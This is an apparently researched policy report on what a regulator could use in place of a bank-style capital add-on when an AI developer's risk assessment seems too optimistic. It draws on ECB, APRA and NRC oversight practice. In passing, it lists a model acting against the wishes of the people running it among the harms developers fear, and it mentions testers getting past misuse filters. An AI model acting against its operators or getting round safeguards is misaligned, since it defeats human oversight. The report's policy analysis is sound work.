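# What could replace a capital add-on when a regulator finds an AI developer's risk assessment inadequate

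## What is a supervisory add-on, and what self-assessments do AI developers make?

A capital add-on is extra capital, above the minimum for all banks, that a supervisor requires a particular bank to hold after reviewing the bank's own risk assessment. The supervisor sets it as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets and can raise or lower it at the next review. The practice goes back to Basel II, a set of international bank rules from 2004, and the largest banks in the euro area now go through the review every year.

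Like banks, AI developers write assessments of their own risks. A regulator that finds one of these too optimistic cannot impose a capital add-on, as a bank supervisor would, because AI developers hold no regulatory capital, so it would need another measure. Whether another measure could serve the same purpose depends a good deal on how capital add-ons work, which is more complicated than a one-line description suggests.

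### Capital and risk-weighted assets

Banks fund themselves mostly with borrowed money, such as deposits, bonds and loans from other banks. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly shareholders' equity, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The bank lends and invests this money along with the money it borrows, rather than setting it aside as cash. If a bank has €100 of loans, €92 of debts and €8 of capital, it can lose €8 on its loans before it owes more than it owns.

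Some kinds of capital absorb losses more reliably than others. *Prudential Capital Requirements for Banks* (Sonbul Iskender, Seal and Carvalho, 2026), a technical note of the International Monetary Fund, describes how the Basel rules rank them. Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), the highest class, consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Additional Tier 1 consists of instruments that the authorities can write off or convert when a trigger occurs. Both absorb losses while the bank is still in business, whereas Tier 2, the lowest class, does so only once the bank has failed.

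How much capital a bank needs depends on what it has lent and to whom. Supervisors therefore set the main requirements relative to risk-weighted assets, the sum of the bank's assets after each is multiplied by a weight for its riskiness. If the weights were 100% for corporate loans and 35% for home mortgages, a €100 million corporate loan would count in full, while €100 million of mortgages would count as €35 million. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks and reviews them yearly in its Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* reports that these banks' risk-weighted assets averaged 33.7% of total assets in early 2025. At that average, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has nearly €300 billion of total assets.

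Some risk weights come from the banks' own models, which supervisors must approve first, so the calculation already includes a self-assessment before any review of the bank's wider judgement begins. Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues (2026), in *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, studied 29 of the world's largest banks and found that average risk weights differ widely between countries. This seems to be partly because some authorities let banks rely on their own models more than other authorities do. The evidence is only suggestive, but authorities may also make up for lenient weights by requiring higher capital ratios.

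### Pillar 1 and Pillar 2

Pillar 1 requires every bank under the Basel rules to hold total capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, including at least 6% in Tier 1 capital (CET1 plus Additional Tier 1) and at least 4.5% in CET1. The rules add a conservation buffer of 2.5% on top of this minimum, all of it CET1, which a bank may run down in bad times. Further buffers apply to the most important banks and in some phases of the credit cycle.

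Rules that apply to every bank will miss some of what is peculiar to one. Under Pillar 2 of the Basel rules, supervisors review a bank's own assessment of its risks and may require more capital than the common minimum set by Pillar 1. Sonbul Iskender and colleagues sort the matters that belong under Pillar 2 into three groups: risks that Pillar 1 measures incompletely, such as heavy lending to a few borrowers or an internal model that produces risk weights that are too low; matters that Pillar 1 ignores, such as weak governance; and outside influences, such as the business cycle. Supervisors rely much more on judgement under Pillar 2, and the Basel rules do not prescribe how to calculate an add-on or which class of capital should fill it.

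### The review, step by step

The bank first carries out its Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process. It reviews all its material risks, including those for which Pillar 1 has no formula, tests its plans against bad scenarios, and estimates how much capital it needs. The board and senior managers oversee this work. The result is the bank's self-assessment, a firm's own account of its risks and of whether its protections are adequate.

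Supervisors then try to determine whether the assessment is sound. They examine the bank on site, review its reports off site, read the external auditors' findings, question management and look at stress-test results. On-site inspections can change their conclusions. In 2025 the ECB changed more scores for interest-rate and credit-spread risk on banks' ordinary lending business than for any other category, which it attributes partly to a multi-year inspection campaign. In the same review, supervisors had concerns about the quality of banks' capital planning and the reliability of their projections, which are core parts of the self-assessment. They told some banks to improve the stress tests in their self-assessments.

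The ECB condenses all this into a score from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk), with pluses and minuses for the 2s and 3s. No bank scored 1 in 2023, 2024 or 2025. Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, reports an average of 2.5 for the 108 banks in the 2026 review, and 86% of banks kept their overall score from the year before.

Regulators differ in how they convert a score into percentage points. The ECB combines its scores with a risk-by-risk assessment. American regulators use stress-test losses to set a bank-specific buffer for large banks. Indonesian regulators link the requirement to supervisory ratings with clear thresholds, while Swedish regulators publish methods for risks that recur across banks and assess the rest case by case. A published formula lets banks see how their requirement is set, but Sonbul Iskender and colleagues point out that it may lack the flexibility for qualitative or emerging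 risks.

In 2025 the ECB sent banks draft decisions by the end of July and final decisions by the end of October, for requirements that took effect the following January. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO disclosed its preliminary outcome with its half-year results, and the final decision was the same. A decision can include both a binding add-on and non-binding guidance. For the Lithuanian bank Artea bankas (2025), the ECB set a binding add-on of 2.55% for 2026, down 0.01 percentage points, and non-binding guidance of 1.75%. In this report, "capital add-on" refers only to the binding figure.

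### What half a percentage point does

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and its supervisor is unconvinced by the bank's self-assessment and imposes an add-on of 0.5 percentage points. The bank must then hold €500 million more capital.

Under EU rules, the bank must meet the add-on with capital of at least the same quality as the Pillar 1 minimum, so it can't simply use the cheapest kind. Of the 8% minimum, 4.5 points (56.25%) must be CET1 and 6 points (75%) must be Tier 1, which includes CET1. For the €500 million add-on, that means at least about €281 million of CET1 and at least €375 million of Tier 1 in total. Tier 2 can cover the remaining €125 million. ABN AMRO's figures fit this rule. Its add-on for 2026 rose by 0.35 percentage points, from 2.25% to 2.60%, mainly because of its interest-only mortgages. ABN AMRO says 0.20 points of the increase must be CET1, which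 is 56.25% of 0.35, rounded to two decimals.

The 56.25% is a minimum, and the ECB (2025) notes that a supervisor may demand a higher share of CET1 when a bank's circumstances warrant it. The ECB required certain banks with persistent gaps in their provisions for old bad loans to meet the relevant add-on entirely in CET1.

To show what happens when a bank falls short, we ignore the quality of capital and assume that the bank in the example had no earlier add-on and faces only the conservation buffer. Before the decision, its minimum was €8 billion, and the buffer brought the total to €10.5 billion. The €0.5 billion add-on sits between the minimum and the buffer, so the minimum rises to €8.5 billion and the top of the buffer to €11 billion.

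If losses then reduce the bank's capital to €10.8 billion, it will be within the buffer, whereas without the add-on it would still have been above it. Automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses apply until the bank has rebuilt its capital, but it stays open and keeps lending.

At €8.4 billion the situation is much more serious, because the bank has fallen below its own minimum, although it would still meet the common one. Baudino and colleagues describe a bank that breaches its minimum requirements as non-viable and bound for resolution, the procedure by which public authorities take charge of a failing bank. Sonbul Iskender and colleagues are more guarded about a breach of the add-on alone. They say the consequences depend on each country's enforcement rules, which may or may not treat it like a breach of Pillar 1. They do argue that an add-on for a bank's own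 risk profile should count as a minimum, not as a buffer to run down under stress. Missing the non-binding guidance is less serious and typically leads to closer supervision or a request for a plan to restore capital, without sanctions.

### How large add-ons are

On 19 November 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it was keeping requirements broadly stable for 2027. The average binding add-on, counting only the part that banks must meet with CET1, is 1.2% of risk-weighted assets. Both newmoney's *ΕΚΤ*, a Greek news report, and Libnanews' *Banks* (2026) present this as a rise from 1.1%, but the rise may be slight, since the ECB (2025) had itself given the 2026 figure as 1.2% a year earlier. According to Libnanews, the ECB also applied a revised procedure for the first time, which should better reflect each bank's risks and avoid counting risks that the basic rules already cover.

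The best figures on how add-ons vary between banks come from the previous round, which set the requirements for 2026. Counting all classes of capital, the average add-on was around 2.1% and the median around 2.25%. Counting only CET1 capital, the middle half of banks had add-ons between 1.1% and 1.4%, the narrowest such range in recent years. Individual banks fall on either side of the average. ING, another Dutch bank, keeps an add-on of 1.70% for 2027, well below ABN AMRO's 2.60%.

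The median add-on is above 2%, so an add-on is a normal part of a large euro-area bank's requirements and does not indicate that the bank's self-assessment was bad. Much of it covers risks that Pillar 1 was not designed to measure. Smaller portions address specific failings, and the ECB publishes some of them separately, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

The clearest case concerns bad loans. A bank that expects to lose money on a loan should deduct the expected loss from its accounts as a provision. If the ECB judges the provisions too low, it covers the gap with a dedicated add-on. Nine banks received one in the 2025 review, ranging from 3 to 18 basis points. For a bank the size of the one in the worked example, that is €30 million to €180 million. Six banks received 10 to 20 basis points for making too little progress in managing loans to highly indebted companies. The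 50 basis points in the worked example and the 35 that ABN AMRO received for its mortgages look large by comparison.

### The supervisor's other tools

Under the Basel rules, supervisors can require a bank to hold more capital, but they can also watch it more closely, order it to repair its controls, restrict its current business, forbid new activities or acquisitions, and limit or stop dividends. The Basel text is explicit that capital is no substitute for fixing fundamentally inadequate risk management. Sonbul Iskender and colleagues write that a capital add-on can protect a bank temporarily while it strengthens its systems, and that the supervisor can withdraw the add-on once the improvements have proved effective.

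Orders of this kind are common. According to *EZB*, a Reuters report (Becker, 2026), the ECB imposed new "qualitative measures" on 78 banks in 2026, down from 100 the year before. These are instructions to correct a weakness rather than demands for more capital or liquidity. A third of the 2026 measures concerned credit risk, 24% internal governance and 12% operational risk. If a bank does not correct the weakness, the ECB can take enforcement action.

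For some weaknesses, an instruction is a more natural response than an add-on. Bentzien reports that 92% of the banks had deficiencies in cybersecurity, in the management of outside suppliers or in their controls over information technology. More capital would help such a bank survive the losses from a cyberattack, but it would not fix the weakness that let the attackers in. Of the faults that bank supervisors deal with, these are probably the most similar to an AI developer's, so any comparison should cover everything a bank supervisor can do. The add-on stands out among these powers because it is an amount, which the supervisor can set at 0.03 percentage points or at 0.5.

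### How AI developers assess their own risks

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers who want a more precise definition often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^26 operations (FLOP).

AI developers say they worry about a fairly short list of severe harms. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, or act against the wishes of the people running it. They set out their views on these dangers in several kinds of document. The names are not standard, and one company may put in a system card what another puts in a risk report.

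The safety framework is the standing policy in which a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous, describes the level at which each becomes a serious concern, and commits to certain safeguards once a model reaches that level. Safeguards are measures that make harm from a model less likely, such as misuse filters, monitoring, access checks and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. The developer is implicitly claiming that these safeguards will be enough if a model reaches that level. A framework does not by itself show how dangerous today's models are.

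A developer typically publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card describes the tests that the developer and sometimes outsiders ran, the results, the safeguards, and the developer's conclusion about which of the framework's levels the model has reached. That conclusion covers one model at about the time of its release. Tests can miss abilities that users later draw out of the model, so a system card may understate the risk even when the developer reports honestly.

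A risk report has a wider scope. The developer assesses its models and safeguards together, sometimes including models that only its own staff use, and estimates how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. Of the four kinds of document, the risk report is the most similar to a bank's internal capital assessment, which also covers the whole firm.

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil wrote safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. The author starts from a claim such as "releasing this model will not give novices meaningful help with biological weapons" and breaks it down into smaller claims, until each is supported by something that a reader can check. One smaller claim might be supported by tests showing that the model lacks the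 relevant knowledge. If the model has that knowledge, the developer instead needs evidence that people who try hard to get around the safeguards fail. This structure helps a sceptical regulator find the step at which the argument fails.

In these documents, as in a bank's self-assessment, the firm that profits from taking the risk also measures it, largely chooses the tests and scenarios, and concludes that its protections suffice. Outsiders know less than the firm and have to work from what it shows them. Firms in both industries face much the same temptation to be too optimistic, even when they act in good faith.

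However, a bank assesses itself under rules that somebody else wrote and submits its assessment to a supervisor whose job is to challenge it, whereas a frontier developer writes its own safety framework and can revise it. The developer's documents go largely to the public, even where the law now requires it to publish them. The main difference is that a bank's assessment ends in an amount of money, and the supervisor can respond with another amount. If the bank says it needs €10 billion and the supervisor says €10.5 billion, the shortfall (the gap between the protection that the firm's self-assessment supports and the protection that the regulator thinks necessary) is €500 million. If a developer concludes that its misuse filters are adequate and the regulator disagrees, there is no agreed unit for measuring the shortfall.

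None of the four documents is linked to a capital requirement. Frontier developers have shareholders' equity, in some cases a great deal of it, but no rule ties the amount to the danger of their models. A regulator that rejects a system card or a risk report therefore has no capital ratio to raise.

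## What does extra capital achieve that a substitute would have to match?

A capital add-on has several effects, and a substitute might reproduce only some of them. They are easiest to see in the earlier example of the bank that must hold €500 million more capital.

### What the extra capital does

The bank can now lose €500 million more before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. The supervisor may have worried about mortgages, but the extra capital absorbs losses from fraud or a computer failure just as well. A supervisor who is wrong about which risk matters most therefore still gets some protection. Measures for AI models tend to be narrower. For example, a filter that stops a model from helping with cyberattacks won't stop it from helping with biological weapons.

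Extra capital also makes risk more expensive for the bank's owners. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders because they lose money first. If shareholders expect 10% a year and lenders 4%, replacing €500 million of debt with equity costs about €30 million a year, ignoring tax. The true cost is probably lower, because a bank with more equity is safer and its shareholders may accept a smaller return, but economists disagree about how much lower. The cost continues until the supervisor lifts the add-on, so the owners have a reason to press the managers to fix the problems that led to it.

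The supervisor can also set the add-on at almost any size, down to a few hundredths of a percentage point, so it never has to choose between ignoring a weakness and closing the bank. The add-on is measured in a unit that the bank already calculates and reports, and that outsiders already check. The bank's self-assessment uses the same unit, so the supervisor can match the add-on to the shortfall.

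Finally, the supervisor can undo the add-on once the bank has repaired the weakness. The bank loses some return while the add-on is in place, but it keeps the capital and can later lend against it or pay it out to shareholders.

### Six tests for a substitute

Six tests for any replacement follow from these effects.

- A measure is graduated if the regulator can apply more or less of it, in steps small enough to treat a slight weakness differently from a grave one.
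- It is measurable if the regulator, the firm and an outside checker would all arrive at the same figure for how much of it is in force.
- It is proportionate to the shortfall if a larger shortfall leads to a stronger measure, for reasons that the regulator can state and the firm can contest.
- It is costly enough to prompt repair if the firm's owners and managers would rather fix the weakness than live with the measure.
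- It is protective in itself if it makes harm less likely or less severe from the day it takes effect, even if the firm never repairs anything.
- It is reversible if the regulator can withdraw it after the repair and the firm then recovers most of what it gave up.

A restriction can be easy to measure without being proportionate to the weakness it addresses. For example, anyone can check whether a 90-day ban has lasted 90 days, but this does not show that 90 days was the right response.

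### Add-ons for weak governance

Many of the European add-ons cover financial risks, such as losses on mortgages. A regulator that rejects an AI developer's risk report is more likely to be worried about weak controls. The closest precedent for that is in Australia, where the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, has imposed add-ons on several firms since 2018 for poor governance and risk management. American regulators instead capped the growth of the bank Wells Fargo.

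The first case was the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. After a series of incidents damaged the bank's reputation, APRA set up an inquiry in August 2017. The panel concluded that "continued financial success dulled the senses of the institution". It found that the board had not challenged managers enough about operational and compliance risks, that no executive clearly owned some of the main risks, and that the system for managing operational risk worked better on paper than in practice. On 1 May 2018 APRA (2018) imposed an add-on of A$1 billion, although it called the bank well capitalised and financially sound. The bank gave an enforceable undertaking to carry out the panel's recommendations, and the add-on was to stay until APRA was satisfied that it had. *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on* (Risk.net) reports that the bank's ratio of CET1, the highest class of capital, fell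 by 27 basis points to 9.8%.

An independent reviewer then reported on the repairs every quarter. APRA halved the add-on in November 2020 because the bank had made progress (APRA, 2020). It removed the remaining A$500 million on 30 September 2022, after the bank had completed the programme and APRA had checked that the improvements would last (APRA, 2022). The removal raised the bank's CET1 ratio by 15 basis points (Commonwealth Bank, 2022).

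APRA had meanwhile asked the boards of 36 large banks, insurers and pension providers whether they had the same weaknesses, and many did. In July 2019 APRA (2019) imposed A$500 million each on ANZ, National Australia Bank (NAB) and Westpac because their self-assessments revealed higher operational risk. The assessments raised no concerns about financial soundness. Each add-on was to last until the bank had finished its planned repairs and closed the gaps it had identified. A month later APRA imposed A$250 million on the insurer Allianz on similar grounds.

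In these cases a regulator read firms' accounts of their own controls and responded with a numerical requirement, which is very close to what an AI regulator would want to do with a risk report. But the Australian firms had admitted their weaknesses, whereas a developer whose report is too optimistic has denied or missed them. APRA's approach may even discourage candour, since a board whose honest assessment led to an A$500 million add-on has a reason to be less frank in the next one. A regulator could counter this by setting larger add-ons for firms whose failings it had to find itself. The Commonwealth Bank, whose failings an outside panel had set out, received twice the add-on of each of the three banks that reported their own, but APRA did not attribute the difference to who had reported the failings.

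The three add-ons from July 2019 had different histories. APRA removed NAB's in March 2024. It added another A$500 million to Westpac's in December 2019. It removed half of Westpac's total in July 2024 because the bank had made progress on governance and risk management (APRA, 2024), and the rest on 15 October 2025, after the bank had completed its repair programme (APRA, 2025).

In August 2024 APRA (2024) raised ANZ's add-on to A$750 million, having seen no significant improvement after several years of repairs. ANZ had also admitted misreporting bond trading data to a government agency. In April 2025 APRA (2025) raised the add-on again, to A$1 billion, after an independent review warned that the failings in the bank's markets business might exist elsewhere in the bank. This time ANZ also gave a court-enforceable undertaking. APRA approved ANZ's new repair plan on 7 November 2025, according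 to ANZ's *Our commitment to uplifting non-financial risk*. According to The Business Times' *ANZ Bank’s profit tops estimates on CEO turnaround strategy*, the first independent progress report pointed to continuing difficulties, partly because the bank was trying to change so much at once. The add-on was still in force at the end of June 2026.

For AI, the most instructive case is probably Medibank, a health insurer. In October 2022 criminals stole 9.7 million records of past and present customers and leaked them when Medibank refused to pay a ransom, as Lander & Rogers' *Case study* recounts. In June 2023 APRA (2023) raised Medibank's capital requirement by A$250 million because of weaknesses in its information security. Medibank had already closed the gaps that let the attackers in, but APRA wanted it to speed up the rest of the work. The law firm Clyde & Co's *A new fight?* (2023) describes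 this as the first time APRA had raised a capital requirement after a cyberattack. Three years later the add-on was still in place. Medibank's *2026 full year results* (2026) calls it temporary and describes the security programme as largely embedded. The A$250 million is about a fifth of the A$1.2 billion of capital that the health insurance business needs.

The Commonwealth Bank, NAB and Westpac all eventually satisfied APRA, but took between four and a little over six years. The Commonwealth Bank and Westpac also had enforceable undertakings and independent reviewers, so it is hard to tell how much the extra capital contributed to the repairs. At ANZ, APRA saw no significant improvement in five years of the add-on. One possible reason is that the add-on was cheap. Assuming the same returns as in the European example, A$500 million of extra equity costs about A$30 million a year. ANZ made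 a cash profit of A$5.8 billion even in 2025, a poor year, according to Shepparton News. A cost of about half a percent of profit seems unlikely to change how a large bank works on its own.

### How APRA chose the amounts

APRA applies these add-ons to banks by increasing their risk-weighted assets. At a capital requirement of 8%, it imposes a A$1 billion add-on by adding A$12.5 billion to a bank's risk-weighted assets. ANZ's *Basel III Pillar 3 Disclosure* (2026) lists that amount separately, out of a total of A$474.1 billion, so anyone can calculate that ANZ's CET1 ratio would be about a third of a percentage point higher without it. ANZ checks its disclosures against its returns to APRA, and its external auditor carries out agreed checks on the annual and half-yearly disclosures.

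The choice of A$1 billion is much less exact. Every amount in these cases is a multiple of A$250 million. In its announcements, APRA explains at length what was wrong at each firm but doesn't show how it calculated the sum from those failings. It is very unlikely that the weaknesses of three banks with different businesses each called for exactly A$500 million. The same sum also affected each bank's capital differently. It was worth 18 basis points of CET1 at ANZ, according to the bank's *APRA to apply additional operational risk capital requirement* (2019), and 16 at NAB, according to interest.co.nz. APRA later raised ANZ's add-on by half in response to a lack of progress and new incidents, without publishing a new estimate of what the weak controls might cost.

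European insurance law also allows an add-on for bad governance, but treats it as a last resort. Under Article 37 of Solvency II, the EU's main law on insurers' capital, a supervisor may impose one in exceptional circumstances, when an insurer's governance falls so far below the legal standards that it cannot properly identify, measure and manage its risks, and other measures are unlikely to fix this in reasonable time. The amount must be proportionate to the material risks that the failings create, but the article gives no formula for calculating it. The supervisor must review the add-on at least once a year and remove it when the insurer has corrected the failings.

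So even in finance, the size of an add-on for poor controls doesn't measure risk. APRA couldn't calculate how much risk a complacent board added, but it acted anyway. An AI regulator that can't calculate how much danger a weak misuse filter adds is not much worse off. But APRA could express its judgement as an amount of capital, a unit that the banks, their investors and their auditors already used, whereas an AI regulator would first have to find a unit.

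### Is an add-on just a fine?

Some of the trade press treats these add-ons as punishment. Kavanagh, in *APRA cuts CBA’s capital add-on*, calls the Commonwealth Bank's a "capital penalty", and *CBA sheds last $6.2bn of Apra’s op RWA add-on*, another Risk.net report, calls it punitive. There are good reasons for this view. APRA described both the Commonwealth Bank and ANZ as financially sound while demanding more capital from them, so it presumably did not think they were about to fail. When it imposed the add-on on Allianz, a member of its executive board said the decision sent a message to all insurers. Ford (2023), in *Medibank responds to APRA hit as share price dives*, reports that investors sold Medibank's shares heavily on the day of the announcement, although they may have been reacting partly to the bad news about its security. Regulators also use fines to put pressure on one firm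 and warn the rest.

The most important difference between an add-on and a fine is that the bank keeps the capital. In 2025 the market regulator also fined ANZ A$240 million for misconduct, which reduced the bank's profit and will not be returned. The A$1 billion of capital that ANZ holds for its add-on still belongs to its shareholders, and it would absorb losses if the bank's weak controls led to any. When APRA lifted the last part of the Commonwealth Bank's add-on, that bank regained the use of A$500 million of capital. If holding the extra capital costs 6% a year, ANZ's add-on would take four years to cost shareholders as much as the fine.

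A fine also punishes something the firm has already done, and it normally stays the same even if the firm reforms the next day. Because an add-on responds to a weakness that still exists, it should end when the weakness is fixed, and the supervisor can impose it before anything has gone badly wrong. In 2025 APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, gave this as his reason for not waiting to act at ANZ.

A capital add-on is partly a penalty, because the owners pay for it as long as it lasts. A regulator could copy that part with a graduated, measurable fine that grows every day until the firm repairs the weakness. But a developer could pay the fine and keep a dangerous model in service, which would leave the public as exposed as before, so a substitute has to protect the public itself as well as cost the developer money.

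### Why a developer's own equity does not do the same work

AI developers have shareholders' equity too, and a lawmaker could in principle require them to hold more of it. It would probably achieve little.

Bank supervisors require capital largely to make a bank less likely to fail, since its failure would hurt depositors and perhaps the wider economy. An AI developer, however, can cause great harm while remaining solvent. If criminals use its model to shut down a chain of hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear the loss, and the developer's capital absorbs none of it unless a court makes the developer pay. Similarly, Medibank's extra A$250 million of capital makes it more certain that the insurer can pay its customers' medical claims, but doesn't undo the leak of their records.

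The harm may also exceed everything the developer owns. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its model contributes to an attack that does $150 billion of damage. Even if a court held the developer liable for all of it, at least $50 billion would go unpaid. The owners can lose only what they have invested, so the last $50 billion of damage gives them no further reason to be careful, which is one argument for compulsory insurance. The victims might recover much less than $100 billion, since a developer's value rests largely on expected future profits, and investors might no longer expect those profits after the attack.

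A bank that has to hold more equity must usually replace debt with equity or hold back dividends, but a developer that already raises most of its money from shareholders might meet the requirement without changing anything, and so at no extra cost.

### Developer D

Developer D is an invented frontier developer used here to test the possible substitutes. It has annual revenue of $20 billion and expects $10 billion of that to come from a model it is about to release. Its risk report concludes that its safeguards make serious cyber misuse of the new model unlikely. The regulator has read the report and the evidence behind it, and thinks this conclusion is too optimistic. Because so much revenue depends on the new model, a measure that delays the release could cost D far more than one that does not.

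How the regulator should treat D depends on how wrong the report is. Three grades of shortfall are enough to show whether a measure can distinguish between cases, and they are hardly coarser than the amounts APRA used. The grades depend on how much harm could follow and how far known safeguards could prevent it.

A minor shortfall means the regulator agrees with D that the model is safe enough to release, but finds part of the evidence weaker than D claims. For example, D may have tested its misuse filters only against well-known tricks, and a few newer tricks may get through. Attackers who used them would gain little they could not find elsewhere, and D could fix the problem with modest work.

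If the shortfall is material, the evidence no longer supports D's conclusion. Outside testers regularly get past the filters, and the model then gives moderately skilled criminals substantial help in breaking into ordinary companies' systems. The damage would be serious but recoverable. Stronger versions of safeguards that D already knows how to build would probably close the gap.

When the shortfall is serious, the regulator believes releasing the model could lead to a disaster. Attackers could use it against hospitals, electricity networks or payment systems in many places at once, and neither D nor the regulator knows of a safeguard that would reliably stop them.

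## Can a regulator tighten requirements step by step without capital?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants, already tightens requirements step by step without capital. Its responses to a plant's failings run from routine inspection to an order to shut down. It has used this system, the Reactor Oversight Process, since 2000. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), critics saw the previous system as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency, which are also common complaints about bank supervision.

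### From a faulty pump to a colour

The NRC divides plant safety into seven areas, including preventing events that could start an accident, keeping safety equipment ready to respond, and protecting the plant from sabotage. It collects two kinds of evidence about these areas.

Performance indicators are figures that the owner reports every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. There are nearly two dozen, according to *Reactor Performance* (2024), the campaign group Beyond Nuclear's record of how the NRC has rated each reactor. Inspection findings are failings discovered at the plant, mostly by NRC inspectors. The NRC stations at least two inspectors at every site.

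Each indicator and each finding gets a colour that shows its importance to safety: Green (very low), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high). For many findings, the colour depends on the estimated increase in the yearly probability of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt. An increase below one in a million is Green, from one in a million to one in 100,000 is White, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 is Yellow, and anything higher is Red.

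Suppose a plant's risk model puts the probability of core damage at 2 in 100,000 a year when everything works, and at 10 in 100,000 when a certain pump is broken. If the pump was broken for three months, the increase is a quarter of 8 in 100,000, or 2 in 100,000, and the finding is Yellow. If it was broken for nine days, the increase is about 2 in a million, and the finding is White. If it was broken for four days, the finding is Green. The same fault can therefore get different colours depending on how long it lasted, which the owner can check and dispute.

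### The Action Matrix

The NRC then uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how to respond to the colours. The version below follows the May 2026 revision of *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, the chapter of the NRC's inspection manual that sets the rules.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the owner identified itself | Routine inspection |
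| 2 | Other White results, however many | Inspects the owner's analysis of the causes and its repairs |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Inspects more widely, and a regional head meets senior managers |
| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | Inspects the whole organisation, expects an outside review of its safety culture, and gets its commitments in writing |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the owner can or will protect the public | Orders the plant to shut down |

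A plant can't leave a column just by waiting. If an indicator turns White and recovers the next quarter, the NRC keeps a substitute finding open until its inspectors are satisfied with the repair. To leave Column 4, a plant must also meet the conditions in a letter that lists its commitments. For up to two years after the plant leaves, the NRC may carry out up to 200 more hours of direct inspection.

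The thresholds determine the minimum response in the first four columns, but Column 5 has no numerical threshold. The NRC gives examples of what might put a plant there, such as managers who repeatedly fail to stop serious problems from recurring, but no number of Red findings automatically leads to a shutdown. The NRC can also order a shutdown from Column 4. In either column, this most drastic step depends on the NRC's judgement, even though the system was built to reduce the role of judgement.

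Senior NRC officials can also depart from the matrix. In April 2010 the NRC approved more oversight of the San Onofre plant in California than the plant's column in the matrix required. The agency's top manager must approve each departure and inform the commissioners, which creates a record of it.

### Palo Verde, down and back

In 2004, inspectors at Palo Verde, a three-reactor plant in Arizona, found that pipes in the emergency cooling system had been partly empty of water for years, which might have stopped the pumps from working after an accident. The finding was Yellow and put the plant in Column 3. At the end of 2006, a White finding about a faulty backup generator moved Unit 3 to Column 4 under the criteria used at the time.

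According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a frequent critic of the NRC, the owner first blamed isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies. The extra inspections then found several more such occurrences, and the owner replaced its senior managers as the plant slid further. Unit 3 returned to routine oversight in March 2009, more than four years after the discovery of the empty pipes, which is about as long as the Commonwealth Bank took to satisfy APRA.

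The inspections themselves cost an owner relatively little. The NRC charges a little over $300 an hour, and routine oversight of a typical two-reactor site took 2,012 hours of direct inspection a year before the latest cuts, or roughly $640,000. The 200 extra hours after Column 4 add only about $60,000. But a 1,000-megawatt reactor that could sell its power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses nearly $1 million in sales for every day it is shut. An owner in Column 4 has to pay for the repairs and knows that a shutdown may come next, which probably matters to it far more than the inspection bill.

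As a substitute for a capital add-on, the matrix is measurable, reversible and graduated, though it has only five steps. By itself, it does much less than an add-on to protect the public. Extra capital absorbs losses from the day a bank holds it, whereas extra inspection helps only if inspectors find something and the owner fixes it. Only the shutdown in Column 5 removes most of the danger at once.

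### Looser triggers in 2025 and 2026

Until this year, three White results in one performance area put a plant in Column 3, on the theory that several small failings may point to a larger one. In June 2025 NRC staff proposed ending this rule, under pressure from a 2024 law that called for more efficient oversight and an executive order to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) gave as one reason that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated White results since 2015.

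That evidence is weaker than it looks because the NRC had already raised the number of White results needed from two to three in December 2015, so the quiet years may partly reflect the higher threshold. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* objected that a trigger that hasn't fired may be working as intended. *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* called the change premature until the NRC understood the combined effect of all its reforms. *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025) called the staff's proposals sound, and the majority agreed. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) recorded the decision in January.

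Under the old rule, the NRC moved the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts to Column 4 in September 2015, after a finding about an unplanned shutdown that January. Power Magazine's *Pilgrim's Woes Continue as NRC Increases Oversight* quotes a regional administrator who saw continuing weaknesses in how the owner identified and resolved problems. The shutdown finding and the other results that counted against the plant were all White, and under the 2026 criteria Pilgrim would have stayed in Column 2.

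Under the same decision, the NRC stopped counting White findings that owners identify themselves, although inspectors still check the repairs. This seems a better change, and both Crowell and Marzano supported it. It gives owners a reason to look for faults and report them, which APRA's add-ons may have failed to give banks that disclosed their own weaknesses. NRC staff estimate that owners identified about a fifth of the White findings in the previous ten years. An AI regulator could similarly respond more mildly to a weakness that a developer disclosed than to one that outside testers found.

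The NRC is also inspecting less. On 25 March 2026 it voted for a leaner programme which, together with earlier and planned changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). That would reduce the 2,012 hours above to about 1,250. Staff point to a safer fleet, in which the number of events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years and reactors now have about half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the oversight system's first five years. These figures depend little on how hard inspectors look, but inspection findings do depend on it. If findings fall after the cuts, it will therefore be difficult to tell whether plants have improved or inspectors have missed more. The NRC has told its staff to assess the combined effect of the changes, with a target date of December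 2028, by which time the changes will have been in force for more than two years.
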